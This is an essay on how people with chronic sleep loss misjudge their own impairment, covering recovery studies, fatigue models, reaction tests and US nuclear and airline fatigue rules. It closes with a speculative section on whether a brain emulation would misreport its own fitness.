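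The five-hour group had never reported a significant rise in sleepiness, so there was no rise for recovery sleep to reverse. But its response speed stayed below baseline on all three recovery days, and its lapses were above baseline on the second and third. A supervisor who relied on the group's ratings would have missed the impairment both during the short nights and afterwards.

The evidence that the three-hour group felt fully recovered is a little weaker than it sounds. Average ratings on two days had to differ by at least 0.44 points to be significantly different, so participants could have remained slightly sleepier than normal without the test detecting it. Three nights with eight hours in bed may also not be enough for people with a large sleep debt to recover.

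Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues (2010), in *Neurobehavioral dynamics following chronic sleep restriction*, tested how well people recover after one night of varying length. Of 159 healthy adults, 142 had four hours in bed for five nights, then one recovery night of zero, two, four, six, eight or ten hours. The other 17 had ten hours every night. Sleep-restricted participants who slept more on the recovery night improved more on every main measure. But even those given ten hours in bed that night, who slept for almost nine, did not fully recover in lapses or in how sleepy and fatigued they felt.

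In this experiment, how people felt did not return to normal before their performance did. In the later experiment by Banks, Jones and colleagues, feeling did recover first, but each recovery group had less than half as many people, so the two results may not conflict.

| Experiment | Short nights | Recovery sleep | Sleepiness ratings | PVT performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belenky and colleagues | 7 with 3 hours in bed | 3 nights of 8 hours in bed | Back to baseline after one night | Still impaired after three |
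| Belenky and colleagues | 7 with 5 hours in bed | 3 nights of 8 hours in bed | Had not risen significantly | Still impaired after three |
| Banks and colleagues, 2010 | 5 with 4 hours in bed | 1 night of 10 hours in bed | Not fully recovered | Not fully recovered |
| Banks and colleagues, 2023 | 5 with 4 hours in bed | 1 night of 12 hours in bed | About back to baseline | Not fully recovered |

None of these experiments found that performance returned to normal while people still felt sleepy. The review *Neural Consequences of Chronic Short Sleep* also concludes that sleepiness improves more than performance does after a week of short nights. It suggests that this may be why so many people repeat the pattern every week, since they feel normal after the weekend.

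After a night of recovery sleep, the next short night may do more harm than the first one did. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* (Guzzetti and Banks, 2022) describes a preliminary experiment in which people had five four-hour nights, one long night of 8 to 12 hours in bed, and then another four-hour night. That last night worsened their attention by nearly twice as much as the first short night had. A worker who feels restored on Monday may be less able to withstand another short night than a colleague who slept normally all along, although both would rate themselves the same.

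Performing well soon after waking can hide the effects of chronic sleep loss. Harvard Magazine's *Effects of sleep loss can be masked, not erased* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly stayed awake for nearly 33 hours, then slept for up to ten. They performed normally shortly after waking. But after two or three weeks, they were severely impaired by 18 hours awake, a level of impairment people normally reach after about 24. Someone's report of feeling fine at 8 a.m. may therefore be accurate at the time but a poor guide to how they will perform that night.

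Different aspects of performance also recover at different rates. In *Observing changes in human functioning during induced sleep deficiency and recovery periods*, average reaction times returned to baseline within a week of normal sleep, but accuracy recovered only partly. A clerk who is back to their usual speed might take that as proof of recovery while still entering more wrong figures than usual.

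### Stimulants

A stimulant can make a tired person feel better without improving their performance by the same amount. In Baranski and Pigeau's 1997 experiment, the stimulant modafinil made participants overconfident about their performance. They had not slept at all, so the effect may be larger or smaller in people who sleep too little each night.

This complicates advice like Network Rail's that tired staff consider caffeine. Caffeine may well help, but a lower sleepiness rating half an hour after a strong coffee is poor evidence that it has helped enough. A supervisor should ask what the worker has taken and when, and give more weight to a rating from before the dose.

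## Judging fitness without relying on the worker's word

A record of hours is the natural place to start, because a supervisor can often use it to work out before a shift roughly how much sleep a worker has had time for. Unlike the worker's own sense of alertness, that amount doesn't change with coffee. The supervisor can then use the record to predict the worker's fitness, give them a short reaction test, and watch them at work or fit a sensor. The later checks take more effort but measure the worker's state at that moment more directly.

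### A record of hours

A roster shows long shifts, short breaks and runs of nights, which make sleep loss more likely. Kayser, Puig and Estepp (2022), in *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, cite a study of medical interns in which those working about 85 hours a week had twice as many attentional failures as those working about 65. A roster is also most useful when sleepiness ratings are weakest, as in the second week of short nights, when the ratings barely change even though the hours worked keep adding up.

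A roster's main weakness is that it records work instead of sleep. Two signallers who both finish at 6 p.m. and start again at 6 a.m. have identical records, even if one goes to bed at nine and the other is kept awake by a new baby. The eCFR's *Work hours*, from the US government's online regulations, requires nuclear plants to count the time a person works for the plant's operator, which leaves out a second job elsewhere. Plants may also ignore unscheduled work from home if it adds up to no more than about half an hour in a break, so a short work call at 3 a.m. can ruin a night's sleep without being counted.

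A supervisor can ask for a sleep diary. This still relies on the worker's word, but the worker is reporting bedtimes, which people can note down, rather than how impaired they are. *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance Using Self-Reported Alertness, Circadian Phase* checked participants' sleep at home for three weeks before the experiment, using written logs, time-stamped voice messages and wrist-worn movement monitors. Few employees would put up with that. Ordinary records are easy to falsify, since a worker can hide a second job and a manager can enter the scheduled finishing time instead of the real one.

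The same hours of sleep also affect people differently. In their review, Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges suggested measuring sleep debt against each person's own daily need. After 14 nights of six hours' sleep, someone who needs seven hours has lost 14 hours and someone who needs nine has lost 42. But they also found that people differ in how badly sleep loss affects them regardless of how much sleep they need, so even knowing each person's sleep debt doesn't settle who is fit to work.

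### Adding up excess wakefulness

A supervisor can use the Pennsylvania researchers' model of excess wakefulness to make a prediction from a record of hours, using only arithmetic. Each day, the supervisor subtracts 15.84 from the number of hours the worker was awake and adds the result to a running total. The researchers estimated that threshold with a standard error of 0.73 hours.

If time in bed counts as sleep, someone who spends six hours a day in bed is awake for the other 18, which is 2.16 hours more than 15.84. Over 14 days, that excess adds up to about 30 hours. A person who stays awake without a break reaches the same excess after about 46 hours (15.84 + 30.24).

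| Time in bed | Excess per day | Excess after 14 days | Hours awake without a break for the same excess | Lapses observed after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.16 hours | 2 hours | 18 | Very small rise |
| 6 hours | 2.16 hours | 30 hours | 46 | Level of one sleepless night |
| 4 hours | 4.16 hours | 58 hours | 74 | Level of two sleepless nights |

During the day after one sleepless night, a person has been awake for roughly 24 to 40 hours, compared with 48 to 64 after two sleepless nights and 72 to 88 after three. The model therefore puts the groups in the right order but somewhat overstates the impairment of both short-sleep groups. It places the four-hour group at three sleepless nights, although their lapses matched two. Using actual sleep instead of time in bed makes the fit slightly worse, with matches at about 53 and 76 hours awake.

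This mismatch may just reflect uncertainty about the threshold. If the true threshold is one standard error higher, at 16.57 hours, the six-hour group matches about 37 hours awake and the four-hour group about 65, and both figures agree well with the lapses. Changing the threshold by 44 minutes moves each figure by more than nine hours because the error repeats every day for two weeks. A supervisor can use the total to spot a bad roster, but not to decide between two workers whose totals are a few hours apart.

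### Czeisler's objection and the two-hour nights

Lost sleep fits the lapses much worse than excess waking does. If everyone needs eight hours a night, the six-hour group lost 28 hours of sleep over two weeks. People who go three nights without sleep lose only 24 hours, yet the six-hour group did only about as badly as people after one sleepless night.

Charles Czeisler, a sleep researcher at Harvard Medical School, called the experiment a milestone in an editorial but objected to the distinction between sleep debt and excess wakefulness. Under the model, four hours in bed lets a person function well for nearly 16 hours, while a sleepless night provides no such benefit. Czeisler asked what a shorter sleep would do. If any amount of sleep had the full effect, an exhausted driver who nodded off for ten seconds could start afresh. He also suggested another explanation, that sleepless people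 decline so fast because they lose their deep, slow-wave sleep, which people on four-hour nights keep.

Van Dongen and Dinges replied that an explanation based on sleep debt needs one mechanism for sleepless nights and another for nights of short sleep, whereas excess wakefulness explains both. They agreed that the question about shorter sleeps was fair and answered it with their data from nine people who spent two hours in bed each night.

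These people slept for 1.77 hours on average. With the full credit, they should have built up 24 − 1.77 − 15.84 = 6.39 excess hours a day, but they performed worse than this total predicted. They got only 0.34 hours of slow-wave sleep, 29% of the average in the four-, six- and eight-hour groups. Van Dongen and Dinges therefore tried giving them 29% of the usual credit, or 4.59 hours. That raised their excess to about 17.6 hours a day, and their lapses were then consistent with everyone else's.

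The correction saves the model but also supports much of Czeisler's argument, because a person's credit now depends on slow-wave sleep. It was also made after the original prediction had failed, using nine people over three days. Van Dongen and Dinges acknowledged that the result did not prove slow-wave sleep essential. Nobody should assume the same adjustment works for a three-hour night or an afternoon nap. A supervisor should not credit a worker with a normal day's wakefulness after less than four hours in bed. By the corrected figures, someone on two-hour nights is closer to someone who isn't sleeping at all than to someone on four-hour nights.

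### Models with a slow process

The running total also can't be right over long periods because it never stops growing. A person who spent six hours in bed every night for a year would build up 788 excess hours, the same total as somebody who had stayed awake for more than a month.

Later models avoid this by adding a slow process that moves towards a limit, such as the number of adenosine receptors in the model by Phillips and colleagues. If such a process has a time constant of 12.5 days, two weeks of short nights would take it about two-thirds of the way to its new level, and two normal nights would then undo only about 15% of that change. After a good weekend, a model with only a fast process might predict that a worker is fit for duty on Monday, while one that also has a slow process would still predict some impairment.

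Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Uncovering Residual Effects of Chronic Sleep Loss on Human Performance*, used waking periods of nearly 33 hours to measure the fast and slow effects of sleep loss separately, and spread sleep and waking across the whole cycle of the body clock. Participants did well soon after waking but declined unusually fast later on, so a model has to make performance fall faster per hour awake after chronic sleep loss, not just subtract a fixed amount.

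The analysis by Bermudez and colleagues, which includes nine people from that experiment, does this with the formula

*P* = *b*₁ + (*b*₂*W* + *b*₃) × *S*(*X*), where *X* = *A* + *b*₆ cos(*C* + *b*₇) + *b*₈*T*

Here *P* is the logarithm of the mean reaction time on the PVT. *W* is the hours of sleep lost so far, *A* is the person's own rating of their alertness, *C* is the stage of the body clock, and *T* is the hours since waking. *S* is an S-shaped curve, and the researchers fitted the constants *b* to the data. The rating, body clock and hours awake combine into the number *X*. Lost sleep multiplies the effect of *X*, so the same long day slows a person's reactions more if they have lost more sleep.

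### The worker's rating compared with the clock

Bermudez and colleagues left out each kind of information in turn to find out how much it contributed. The table gives the adjusted R², which is roughly the share of the variation in reaction times that the formula explains.

| Information used | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| Body clock | 0.352 |
| Hours since waking | 0.440 |
| Sleep lost so far | 0.505 |
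| Worker's own rating | 0.529 |
| Own rating and sleep lost | 0.650 |
| Body clock, hours since waking and sleep lost | 0.663 |
| All four | 0.728 |

The person's own rating predicts fitness only slightly better than the amount of sleep lost does. A supervisor who knew only the three objective facts would judge fitness better than one who had only the worker's rating. The rating still adds something to those facts, so it makes sense to collect both.

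Predictions based on the rating alone were also sometimes far off. The worst was a mean reaction time more than 13 seconds too fast, presumably for someone who was asleep for much of the test. When predictions used all four kinds of information, the largest error in that direction was 1.1 seconds.

These figures overstate how well the formula predicts performance, because the researchers fitted and tested it on the same 17 people and allowed for differences between them. Without that allowance, R² fell from 0.728 to 0.401. The lower figure is closer to what a supervisor could expect when predicting a new employee's performance. The predictions would improve once the supervisor had a few months of test results for that employee.

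With about 50 hours of lost sleep, the formula also systematically predicted reactions that were too fast in the first hours after waking in the biological night, when people's own ratings mislead them most. Early in a night shift, the prediction and the worker's own feeling can therefore both be too optimistic.

Employers can easily collect ratings and hours since waking. Measuring lost sleep requires a reliable log, and the stage of the body clock is hardest to get, though Bermudez and colleagues suggest estimating it from a person's recent sleep times. People can manipulate all of these inputs. A worker can add an hour to each night in the log. If rosters must stay below a certain predicted risk, a scheduler can adjust the assumed travel and sleep times until the rosters pass, without anyone getting more rest.

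### A short test before the shift

A reaction test can catch workers the records miss, such as the signaller with the new baby. The ten-minute PVT is long for the start of a shift, so employers and researchers often prefer shorter versions. The best-known one lasts three minutes, with gaps of one to four seconds between signals, and lowers the threshold for a lapse from 500 to 355 milliseconds.

A poor score shows that the person's attention is slow or unstable but doesn't show why. Kayser and colleagues point out that boredom, mind-wandering and a heavy mental load also cause lapses. The cause matters less for deciding whether to stop work than for deciding what to do next. Someone who reacts too slowly to drive a train should stop whether the cause is short sleep or a fever, but ten hours in bed may not help if it's a fever.

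Choosing the pass mark is difficult. Failing everyone who has a single lapse would be far too strict. In the experiments analysed by Bermudez and colleagues, 73% of 5,026 ten-minute tests contained at least one lapse, as did 43% of the tests taken when people gave their highest alertness ratings. The participants were on very long days and many were short of sleep, so ordinary workers should lapse less often. Still, most workplaces would soon drop a rule that sent home two-fifths of the people who felt most alert.

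Suppose 20 workers out of 100 are too impaired to work safely. The invented figures below show what happens as the pass mark becomes stricter.

| Lapses needed to fail | Impaired workers caught | Fit workers failed | Impaired workers among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 8 of 84 (10%) |
| 5 or more | 16 of 20 | 12 of 80 | 4 of 72 (6%) |
| 3 or more | 19 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 1 of 49 (2%) |

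At the strictest pass mark, most of the people who fail are fit to work. Whether that is acceptable depends on the job. A control room with spare staff might accept it because only one impaired worker gets through. A small hospital ward would probably be less safe overall if it sent half its nurses home.

Comparing people with their own rested scores should reduce both kinds of mistake, because some people are naturally quicker than others. Employers have to collect those scores when people are rested. If a worker takes the baseline test during a run of short nights, the employer will later be comparing one impaired state with another.

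Passing the PVT shows only that a worker was alert during the test. A three-minute version would probably miss people who slow down only later, as those tested at the end of a working week did. The PVT also doesn't test judgement or the accuracy of a clerk's records.

Workers can cheat by responding slowly on purpose when the employer measures their baseline. They can also make an extra effort for the three minutes of the test, or drink coffee shortly beforehand, which may improve their reactions but can wear off before the shift ends. Retesting gives an impaired worker more chances to pass. With the middle pass mark in the table, an impaired worker has a 20% chance of passing a single test, and would pass at least one of three 49% of the time if the attempts were independent. The real figure would be lower because PVT scores are fairly repeatable, but an employer should still decide in advance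 how many attempts to allow and count all of them.

### An observer or a sensor

Once the shift has started, other people may notice a worker yawning, answering slowly or closing their eyes. A colleague who knows the person well may notice them being unusually quiet or careless. But a lapse of half a second is almost impossible to see, and it can be enough to make a driver brake late. A supervisor who stops to talk may also miss the sleepiness, because conversation wakes people up. A signaller may chat normally for five minutes and then drift off when left alone at the panel.

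A supervisor may overlook a worker's impairment because no replacement is available or, on a night shift, because the supervisor is just as tired. The eCFR's *Fatigue assessments* addresses part of this problem at nuclear plants by keeping people from judging their own earlier decisions. If someone notices a worker who seems impaired, a different trained person must carry out the assessment. After an accident or similar event, the assessor cannot be anyone who directed the work on site, assessed the people involved for fatigue in the preceding 24 hours, or approved the extra hours they were working.

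Sensors can monitor a worker all night, and their readings aren't affected by fatigue or staffing pressure. After sleep loss, people close their eyelids more, their eye movements change speed and their pupils react differently to light. These signs are hard to interpret one at a time. People blink more often when they are fatigued, but also when their task is easier or the road is simpler, so a blink count alone could make an alert driver on a quiet stretch of motorway look sleepy. Kayser and colleagues, who describe this problem, think combining several behavioural and bodily signals would work better.

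Their review is mainly about total sleep deprivation, so sensors may be less sensitive to the effects of many short nights. Eye closure is also a late sign, and a worker may have been missing signals for hours before it appears. Workers can also defeat sensors easily, for example by turning away from a camera. Supervisors should treat an alarm as a reason to check on the worker and be careful about concluding anything from the absence of one.

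### Rules for nuclear workers

US rules for nuclear plants combine most of these checks. They cover workers such as reactor operators, maintenance staff and guards, and start with limits on working hours.

| Period | Limit in *Work hours* |
|---|---|
| Any 24 hours | At most 16 hours of work |
| Any 48 hours | At most 26 hours of work |
| Any 7 days | At most 72 hours of work |
| Between shifts | At least 10 hours off, or 8 when a crew changes schedule |
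| Any 9 days | At least one break of 34 hours |
| Up to 6 weeks | At most 54 hours a week on average, or a minimum number of days off |

People can obey these limits and still sleep too little. Six 12-hour shifts total 72 hours, within the weekly limit. A worker who also spends two hours a day on travel and four on meals, washing and family has six hours left for bed. Six such nights add about 13 hours of excess wakefulness, roughly as much as staying awake for 29 hours straight.

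Under the *Fatigue assessments* regulation, an employer may not conclude that a worker is unimpaired by fatigue solely because they stayed within the limits on working hours. An assessment must consider recent sleep loss, fatigue built up over time and the time of day.

An employer needs a waiver to let someone exceed the limits. The eCFR's *Waivers and exceptions* requires a manager to decide that the extra work is necessary for safety or security, and a trained supervisor to assess the worker face to face no more than four hours before it begins. The supervisor must consider at least the previous 14 days of work, the time of day, and whether fatigue could affect tasks where mistakes are especially dangerous. Fourteen days is long enough to cover the whole Pennsylvania experiment, whereas a supervisor who looked only at the previous night could miss most of the harm.

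Workers can stop the extra work by declaring themselves too tired. The eCFR's *Self-declarations* (2008) then requires the employer to immediately take them off the duties that the fatigue rules cover. If another rule requires them to stay at the post, the employer must immediately arrange a replacement. The worker gets at least ten hours off before returning to those duties.

A declaration has less effect when no waiver is involved. The employer must either give the worker ten hours off or assess their fatigue, and can return them to duty sooner after a second assessment. The eCFR's *General provisions* requires plants to have a procedure for workers who disagree with the result and to describe the disciplinary actions that may follow an assessment. Some discipline may be reasonable if a worker deliberately stayed up all night, but people who fear it will be slower to admit they are tired.

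The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) amended these rules on 30 March 2026 to let plants licensed under its new rules for advanced reactors assess workers by video, if a trained person is in the room with them. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on 26 June, would extend this to other plants. It would also let plants use alternative fatigue controls for up to 60 days when a storm, epidemic or similar emergency forces staff to stay on site, and would end the annual reports on waivers and fatigue.

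The NRC argues that the reports have become unnecessary because waivers are few and have declined since the limits took effect in 2009, which it takes as a sign that the limits work. The decline is evidence that plants keep within the limits more often, but not that people sleep enough. Without the reports, plants would still have to keep the records for inspectors, but a slow change across the industry would be easier to miss. The 60-day exception is a larger worry because it could last more than four times as long as the Pennsylvania experiment.

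The proposal was still pending on 22 October 2026, when the NRC finalized a different rule, on test data from demonstration reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes that rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's order to speed up licensing. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a separate proposal from May would let some operators of very small reactors design their own fitness programmes if they showed, for instance, that no credible human error could expose anyone to more than 1 rem of radiation. This is sensible in principle, because a tired worker who can do little harm needs less checking than one who could cause a disaster.

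### Rules for airline crews

US airline rules rely more on crew members' own reports. *Flight and Duty Limitations and Rest Requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits flight time, time on duty and consecutive night work, and sets minimum rest periods. Within those limits, crew members must also report on their own fitness.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2012), unchanged as of December 2025, bars an airline from letting crew members continue a duty period once they report being too fatigued. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adds that the airline must replace the person with someone who is fit. Unlike a nuclear plant, the airline can't overrule the report with its own assessment.

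Before they fly, crew members must also state that they are fit. The FAA (2015) said in a letter explaining the rule that this applies to every flight segment, so a pilot with four flights in a day must make the statement four times. That gives pilots regular chances to stop, and signing a false statement is harder than saying nothing.

For a pilot, being fit means being "capable of performing assigned duties at the highest degree of safety". Pilots who sign that they are fit are therefore predicting how well they will perform, which people who have lost sleep do poorly. The section on fitness doesn't set a maximum number of hours awake. The FAA's *Clarification of fitness for duty standards under 14 C.F.R. § 117.5* responds to a correspondent who asked whether crew members could certify themselves fit after 16 hours awake, and then after 18. In the excess-wakefulness model, 16 hours is almost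 exactly the normal daily limit on time awake, so these crew members would have reached it before a long flight began. Another FAA letter addresses whether pilots may affirm that they are fit while counting on some rest during the flight.

### Why "I am too tired" counts for more than "I am fine"

Under these rules, a pilot's report of being too tired ends the duty period, but a report of being fit doesn't entitle the pilot to fly beyond the hour limits. There are good reasons for this difference, even though people may be no better at recognizing impairment than fitness.

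Admitting tiredness can hurt a worker, so few do it without cause. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are impaired. Six of those 20 say they are too tired to work, and so do four of the 80 fit workers. Six of the ten workers who report tiredness are therefore impaired, so a report of tiredness raises the probability of impairment from 20% to 60%. The other 90 say they are fine, but 14 of them are impaired, so a report of fitness lowers the probability only to about 16%.

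Clearing an unfit worker can also cost far more than replacing a fit one. If an accident would cost 50 times as much as a replacement, it is worth replacing anyone with more than a 2% chance of causing one. Lowering the probability of impairment from 20% to 16% will rarely change that decision.

The inequality depends on how employers treat the reports. If saying "I am too tired" earned a paid day off without any checks, more rested people would say it and the report would mean less. If employers punished people for saying it, almost everyone would say "I am fine" instead, and that report would become nearly worthless. The nuclear rules are a reasonable compromise. A tired worker can get at least ten hours off, but the employer keeps a record of any assessment and can look into repeated declarations.

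A supervisor can therefore take a worker off duty just because they say they are too tired, but needs more than the worker's word that they are fine to keep them on. A signaller who reports feeling fine after twelve nights with six hours in bed has built up about 26 hours of excess wakefulness, as much as someone who has been awake for 42 hours. Before leaving this signaller in charge of the panel, the supervisor needs a good reason to think they are an exception, such as a recent test score close to their rested one.

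## Whether an emulated mind would misjudge itself in the same way

If the signaller were an emulation, the supervisor would have much less evidence to use. All the evidence on short nights comes from people, and nobody has an emulated human mind to test. Whether such a mind would misjudge its fitness has to be inferred, partly from the sleep research and partly from what designers expect an emulation to contain.

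### How far brain emulation has got

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a software copy of a fruit fly's brain that walks and grooms itself in a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the copy has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, and it can't form memories. Its neurons add up incoming signals and fire when the total passes a threshold. Such a model probably has no part that changes over days, so two weeks of short nights would not change it.

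Work on the human brain is much further behind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that researchers had imaged only about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, finely enough to map its synapses, the connections between neurons. The largest simulation they describe has 86 billion neurons, as many as a real brain, but its builders estimated the connections from brain scans that can't show single synapses. It also ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so repeating the Pennsylvania experiment at that speed would take two and a half to four and a half years.

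Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulations, which produce the same outputs as a brain, from emulations, which produce them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but it will probably make up an answer about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. A simulation could also report tiredness without being tired. For example, a model trained on a signaller's messages might write "I'm shattered" at 4 a.m. only because the signaller often did.

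Stanford University's planned "digital twin" of the human brain would probably count as a simulation in this sense. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team wants to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over the next five years. Such imaging doesn't show what individual neurons do.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, suggests the late 2040s, with a possible error of 20 to 50 years. Advanced AI could bring this forward. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, argues that even a superintelligent AI would need at least about a year, because somebody would still have to grow neurons for experiments, test the method on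 a mouse, and then slice and scan a human brain.

### The argument from fidelity

The simplest reason to expect an emulation to misjudge itself is that it would be a good copy of someone who does:

1. An emulation accurate enough to do a person's job also reproduces how that person tires.
2. It also reproduces how that person reports being tired.
3. People who sleep too little for days or weeks report their impairment poorly.
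4. So an emulation that sleeps too little would report its impairment poorly too.

The third premise has the best evidence, but it needs qualifying. People who regularly sleep too little usually know they are doing worse, but not how much worse or which answers they got wrong. The conclusion needs the same qualification, because an emulated clerk might well admit to being tired and still let a dozen bad records through.

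The first premise is much less certain. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) list levels of success for an emulation. The third requires it to produce basic kinds of activity typical of the species, and one of their two examples is slow-wave sleep, so they expect sleep to appear fairly early. But they list the ability to do a human job as a separate criterion, and say it isn't obvious how that criterion relates to the others. An emulation might therefore be able to do a clerk's job without getting tired the way a human clerk does.

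Whether an emulated mind would misjudge itself in the same way depends largely on how long it has to run. According to the LessWrong essay, neurons respond within milliseconds, while synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours, and form or disappear over days to weeks. Models that leave out these slower changes may behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Sandberg and Bostrom think designers could probably ignore the growth of new neurons if an emulation only had to work faithfully for a few days. Chronic sleep restriction can also take a few days to do noticeable harm, as it did in the drivers on five hours in bed. An employer who tested an emulated clerk for two days would therefore learn very little about its second week.

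The amount of biological detail also matters. Sandberg and Bostrom rank models in levels by how much detail they include, and the experts at their 2007 workshop mostly expected an emulation to need a level between 4 and 6. The last column below is an inference from Phillips and colleagues' account of sleep loss, in which adenosine changes quickly and its receptors change slowly.

| Level | Detail added | Memory for a human brain | Part of the adenosine account included |
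|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of neurons and states of synapses | 8,000 terabytes | None |
| 5 | Ion channels, voltages and currents | 10,000 terabytes | Perhaps some effects on each cell |
| 6 | Amounts of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1 million terabytes | Adenosine |
| 7 | Amounts of proteins | 10 million terabytes | Number of receptors |

A level 6 emulation could get sleepy by bedtime and recover overnight without ever showing the slow decline. Designers could add that decline to a coarser model as a single slowly changing number, but only if they knew it mattered. Zanichelli and colleagues found that current models still mostly leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how neurons respond. Yet they include it, along with lasting changes in the connections between neurons, among their minimum requirements for an emulation.

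The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum points out in *Everything and More* (2022) that a map of the brain's wiring leaves out hormones and substances such as serotonin and histamine. He quotes two neuroscientists who note that drugs can quickly bring on sleep or excitement, probably without changing the wiring. Two brains with identical wiring could therefore differ in how sleepy they are.

The same chemicals also affect how the brain works when it is wide awake. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, they act on every neuron and synapse. A copy without them might not tire, but it might also fail at the job. The first premise is therefore plausible for an emulation that holds a job for months and learns as it goes, but there is little reason to believe it for one that runs for an afternoon.

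### Whether it would describe its tiredness as the person did

The second premise looks safer, since the copy would include the parts of the brain that produce a sleepiness rating. But ratings also depend on people's beliefs and on signals from their bodies.

An emulation would know that it was software. If it believed that software doesn't get tired, it might rate its own work higher than the original person would have, even if the copy were otherwise perfect. It might also feel fewer physical signs of tiredness. Sandberg and Bostrom say that a basic emulation need not have all the original senses, so an emulated clerk's eyes might never feel heavy after staying up too late.

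Researchers could test both premises at once. Each person responds to short nights in much the same way each time, so a good copy should share the original's pattern. Before the scan, which destroys the brain, the person would spend two weeks on six-hour nights, rating their sleepiness and taking the PVT. The emulation would later do the same. If its lapses rose like the person's and its ratings levelled off where the person's did, the argument would be well supported for that emulation. As far as the 2025 report shows, nobody has proposed a standard test of this kind, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations.

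### An emulation that needs sleep and gets too little

The argument is strongest if the emulation keeps the human need for sleep and its operators restrict that sleep. They would have a strong financial motive to do so. The LessWrong essay estimates that an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, at up to about five times human speed. At five times human speed, eight hours of sleep would take 96 minutes and cost $32,000 to $128,000. Allowing six hours instead would save $8,000 to $32,000 a night.

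If the emulation followed the Pennsylvania pattern, its self-ratings would level off after the first night or two while its lapses kept increasing. It would go through two weeks of short nights in less than three days of outside time. A supervisor who asked on Monday evening and again on Wednesday evening would hear nearly the same answer, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the emulation was coping.

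### An emulation that no longer feels sleepy

Designers might weaken an emulation's feeling of sleepiness without removing whatever causes the lapses, either out of kindness or because customers dislike dealing with a worker who seems tired. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation may not need to feel pain from simulated inflammation, which they call "unnecessary verisimilitude". A designer could easily take the same view of sleepiness.

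Suppose a clerk rates their sleepiness at 3 on the KSS when rested and 7 after a night without sleep. If designers halve that rise, the emulated clerk reports 5 after the same night, which is below Network Rail's amber zone, but has just as many lapses. After two weeks of short nights, a one-point rise becomes half a point, which hardly matters because the rating was already a poor guide. The change does most harm when someone has been awake far too long and is fighting sleep, which is when human ratings work best.

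It could also spoil other kinds of self-report. An emulation that felt fresh might overrate its work, much as sleepless people on modafinil did. And an emulation that never felt sleepy would have less reason to stop for the night, so its sleep loss might well grow faster than a person's.

If Horne is right that some sleepiness is just a readiness to doze off in dull surroundings, designers might do no harm by removing it and could make the emulation's life more pleasant. But an emulation whose deficit has gone and one that has only stopped feeling it would both say "I feel fine". Designers would need to give it a reaction test to find out which they had built. The test should preferably follow several weeks of short nights rather than one.

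### Faults that no human brain has had

An emulation might also get worse for reasons unrelated to sleep. According to the LessWrong essay, if designers get the slow rules of learning slightly wrong, the emulation may come to differ from the original person in its emotions and ways of learning, much as people change after long use of a drug. It could even reach states that are impossible in a living brain.

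For example, suppose a small error strengthens synapses by 0.1% each subjective day. After two weeks they are 1.4% too strong, which testers could easily miss. After a year they are 44% too strong. An emulation running at five times human speed would reach that point in 73 calendar days.

The emulation might never feel sleepy. A faulty rule for simulating synapses need not affect adenosine, or whatever else makes people sleepy, so the emulation could truthfully rate its sleepiness at 2 on the day its performance collapsed. People have not evolved a feeling that warns of modelling errors, because no human has ever had such errors.

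Missing signals from the body are another possible cause. The brain normally receives hormones and nutrients, and Sandberg and Bostrom think designers would have to simulate some of this chemistry. They also cite a 1966 study as evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days. An emulated clerk that processes invoices and has hardly any body might have similar problems by the end of its first week. People have at least experienced something like that deprivation, but nobody has experienced, say, a hormone that stays at exactly the same level for a year.

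The emulation might still notice its mistakes, particularly if the job gave it feedback. But the same faulty rule could affect the circuits that detect errors and its memory of how well it used to work. The fault could also make it feel dreadful while its work remained excellent. With ordinary sleep loss, a supervisor can at least guess that the problem is growing even if the worker's self-rating stays flat. With the emulation, nobody would know whether its reports overstated or understated its fitness. The argument from fidelity therefore fails, but the emulation's reports are no more believable as a result.

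### If an emulation needs no sleep

The strongest objection is that an emulation may have no deficit to misreport. Perhaps a brain needs sleep only to restore living tissue, which uses up fuel, produces waste and wears out. Software has no tissue to restore, so an emulation might not need even Horne's core sleep.

If designers held adenosine at a normal rested level, the model by Phillips and colleagues predicts that it would not build up during the day and that its receptors would not slowly increase over the weeks. The body clock might still make the emulation drowsy at night, but designers could perhaps deal with that too. An emulation that then worked day and night at full capacity would be right to say it was fine.

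This may turn out to be true, but sleep seems to do more than housekeeping. According to the LessWrong essay, sleep loss badly disrupts memory consolidation. If sleep helps the brain store what it has learned, an emulation that learns on the job would need sleep or a substitute for it. Without either, it might process today's invoices perfectly but forget most of what its manager taught it this morning, and it would be unlikely to report the loss because it wouldn't remember what it had lost.

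Removing the need for sleep would also undercut one of the main attractions of emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom hope that designers can copy a brain by getting its parts right, without understanding how the whole works. But a good copy of a neuron responds to a long time awake as a neuron does, whether or not there is any real waste to clear. To remove that response safely, designers would have to know what else depends on it. A mistake might create one of the unfamiliar faults described above.

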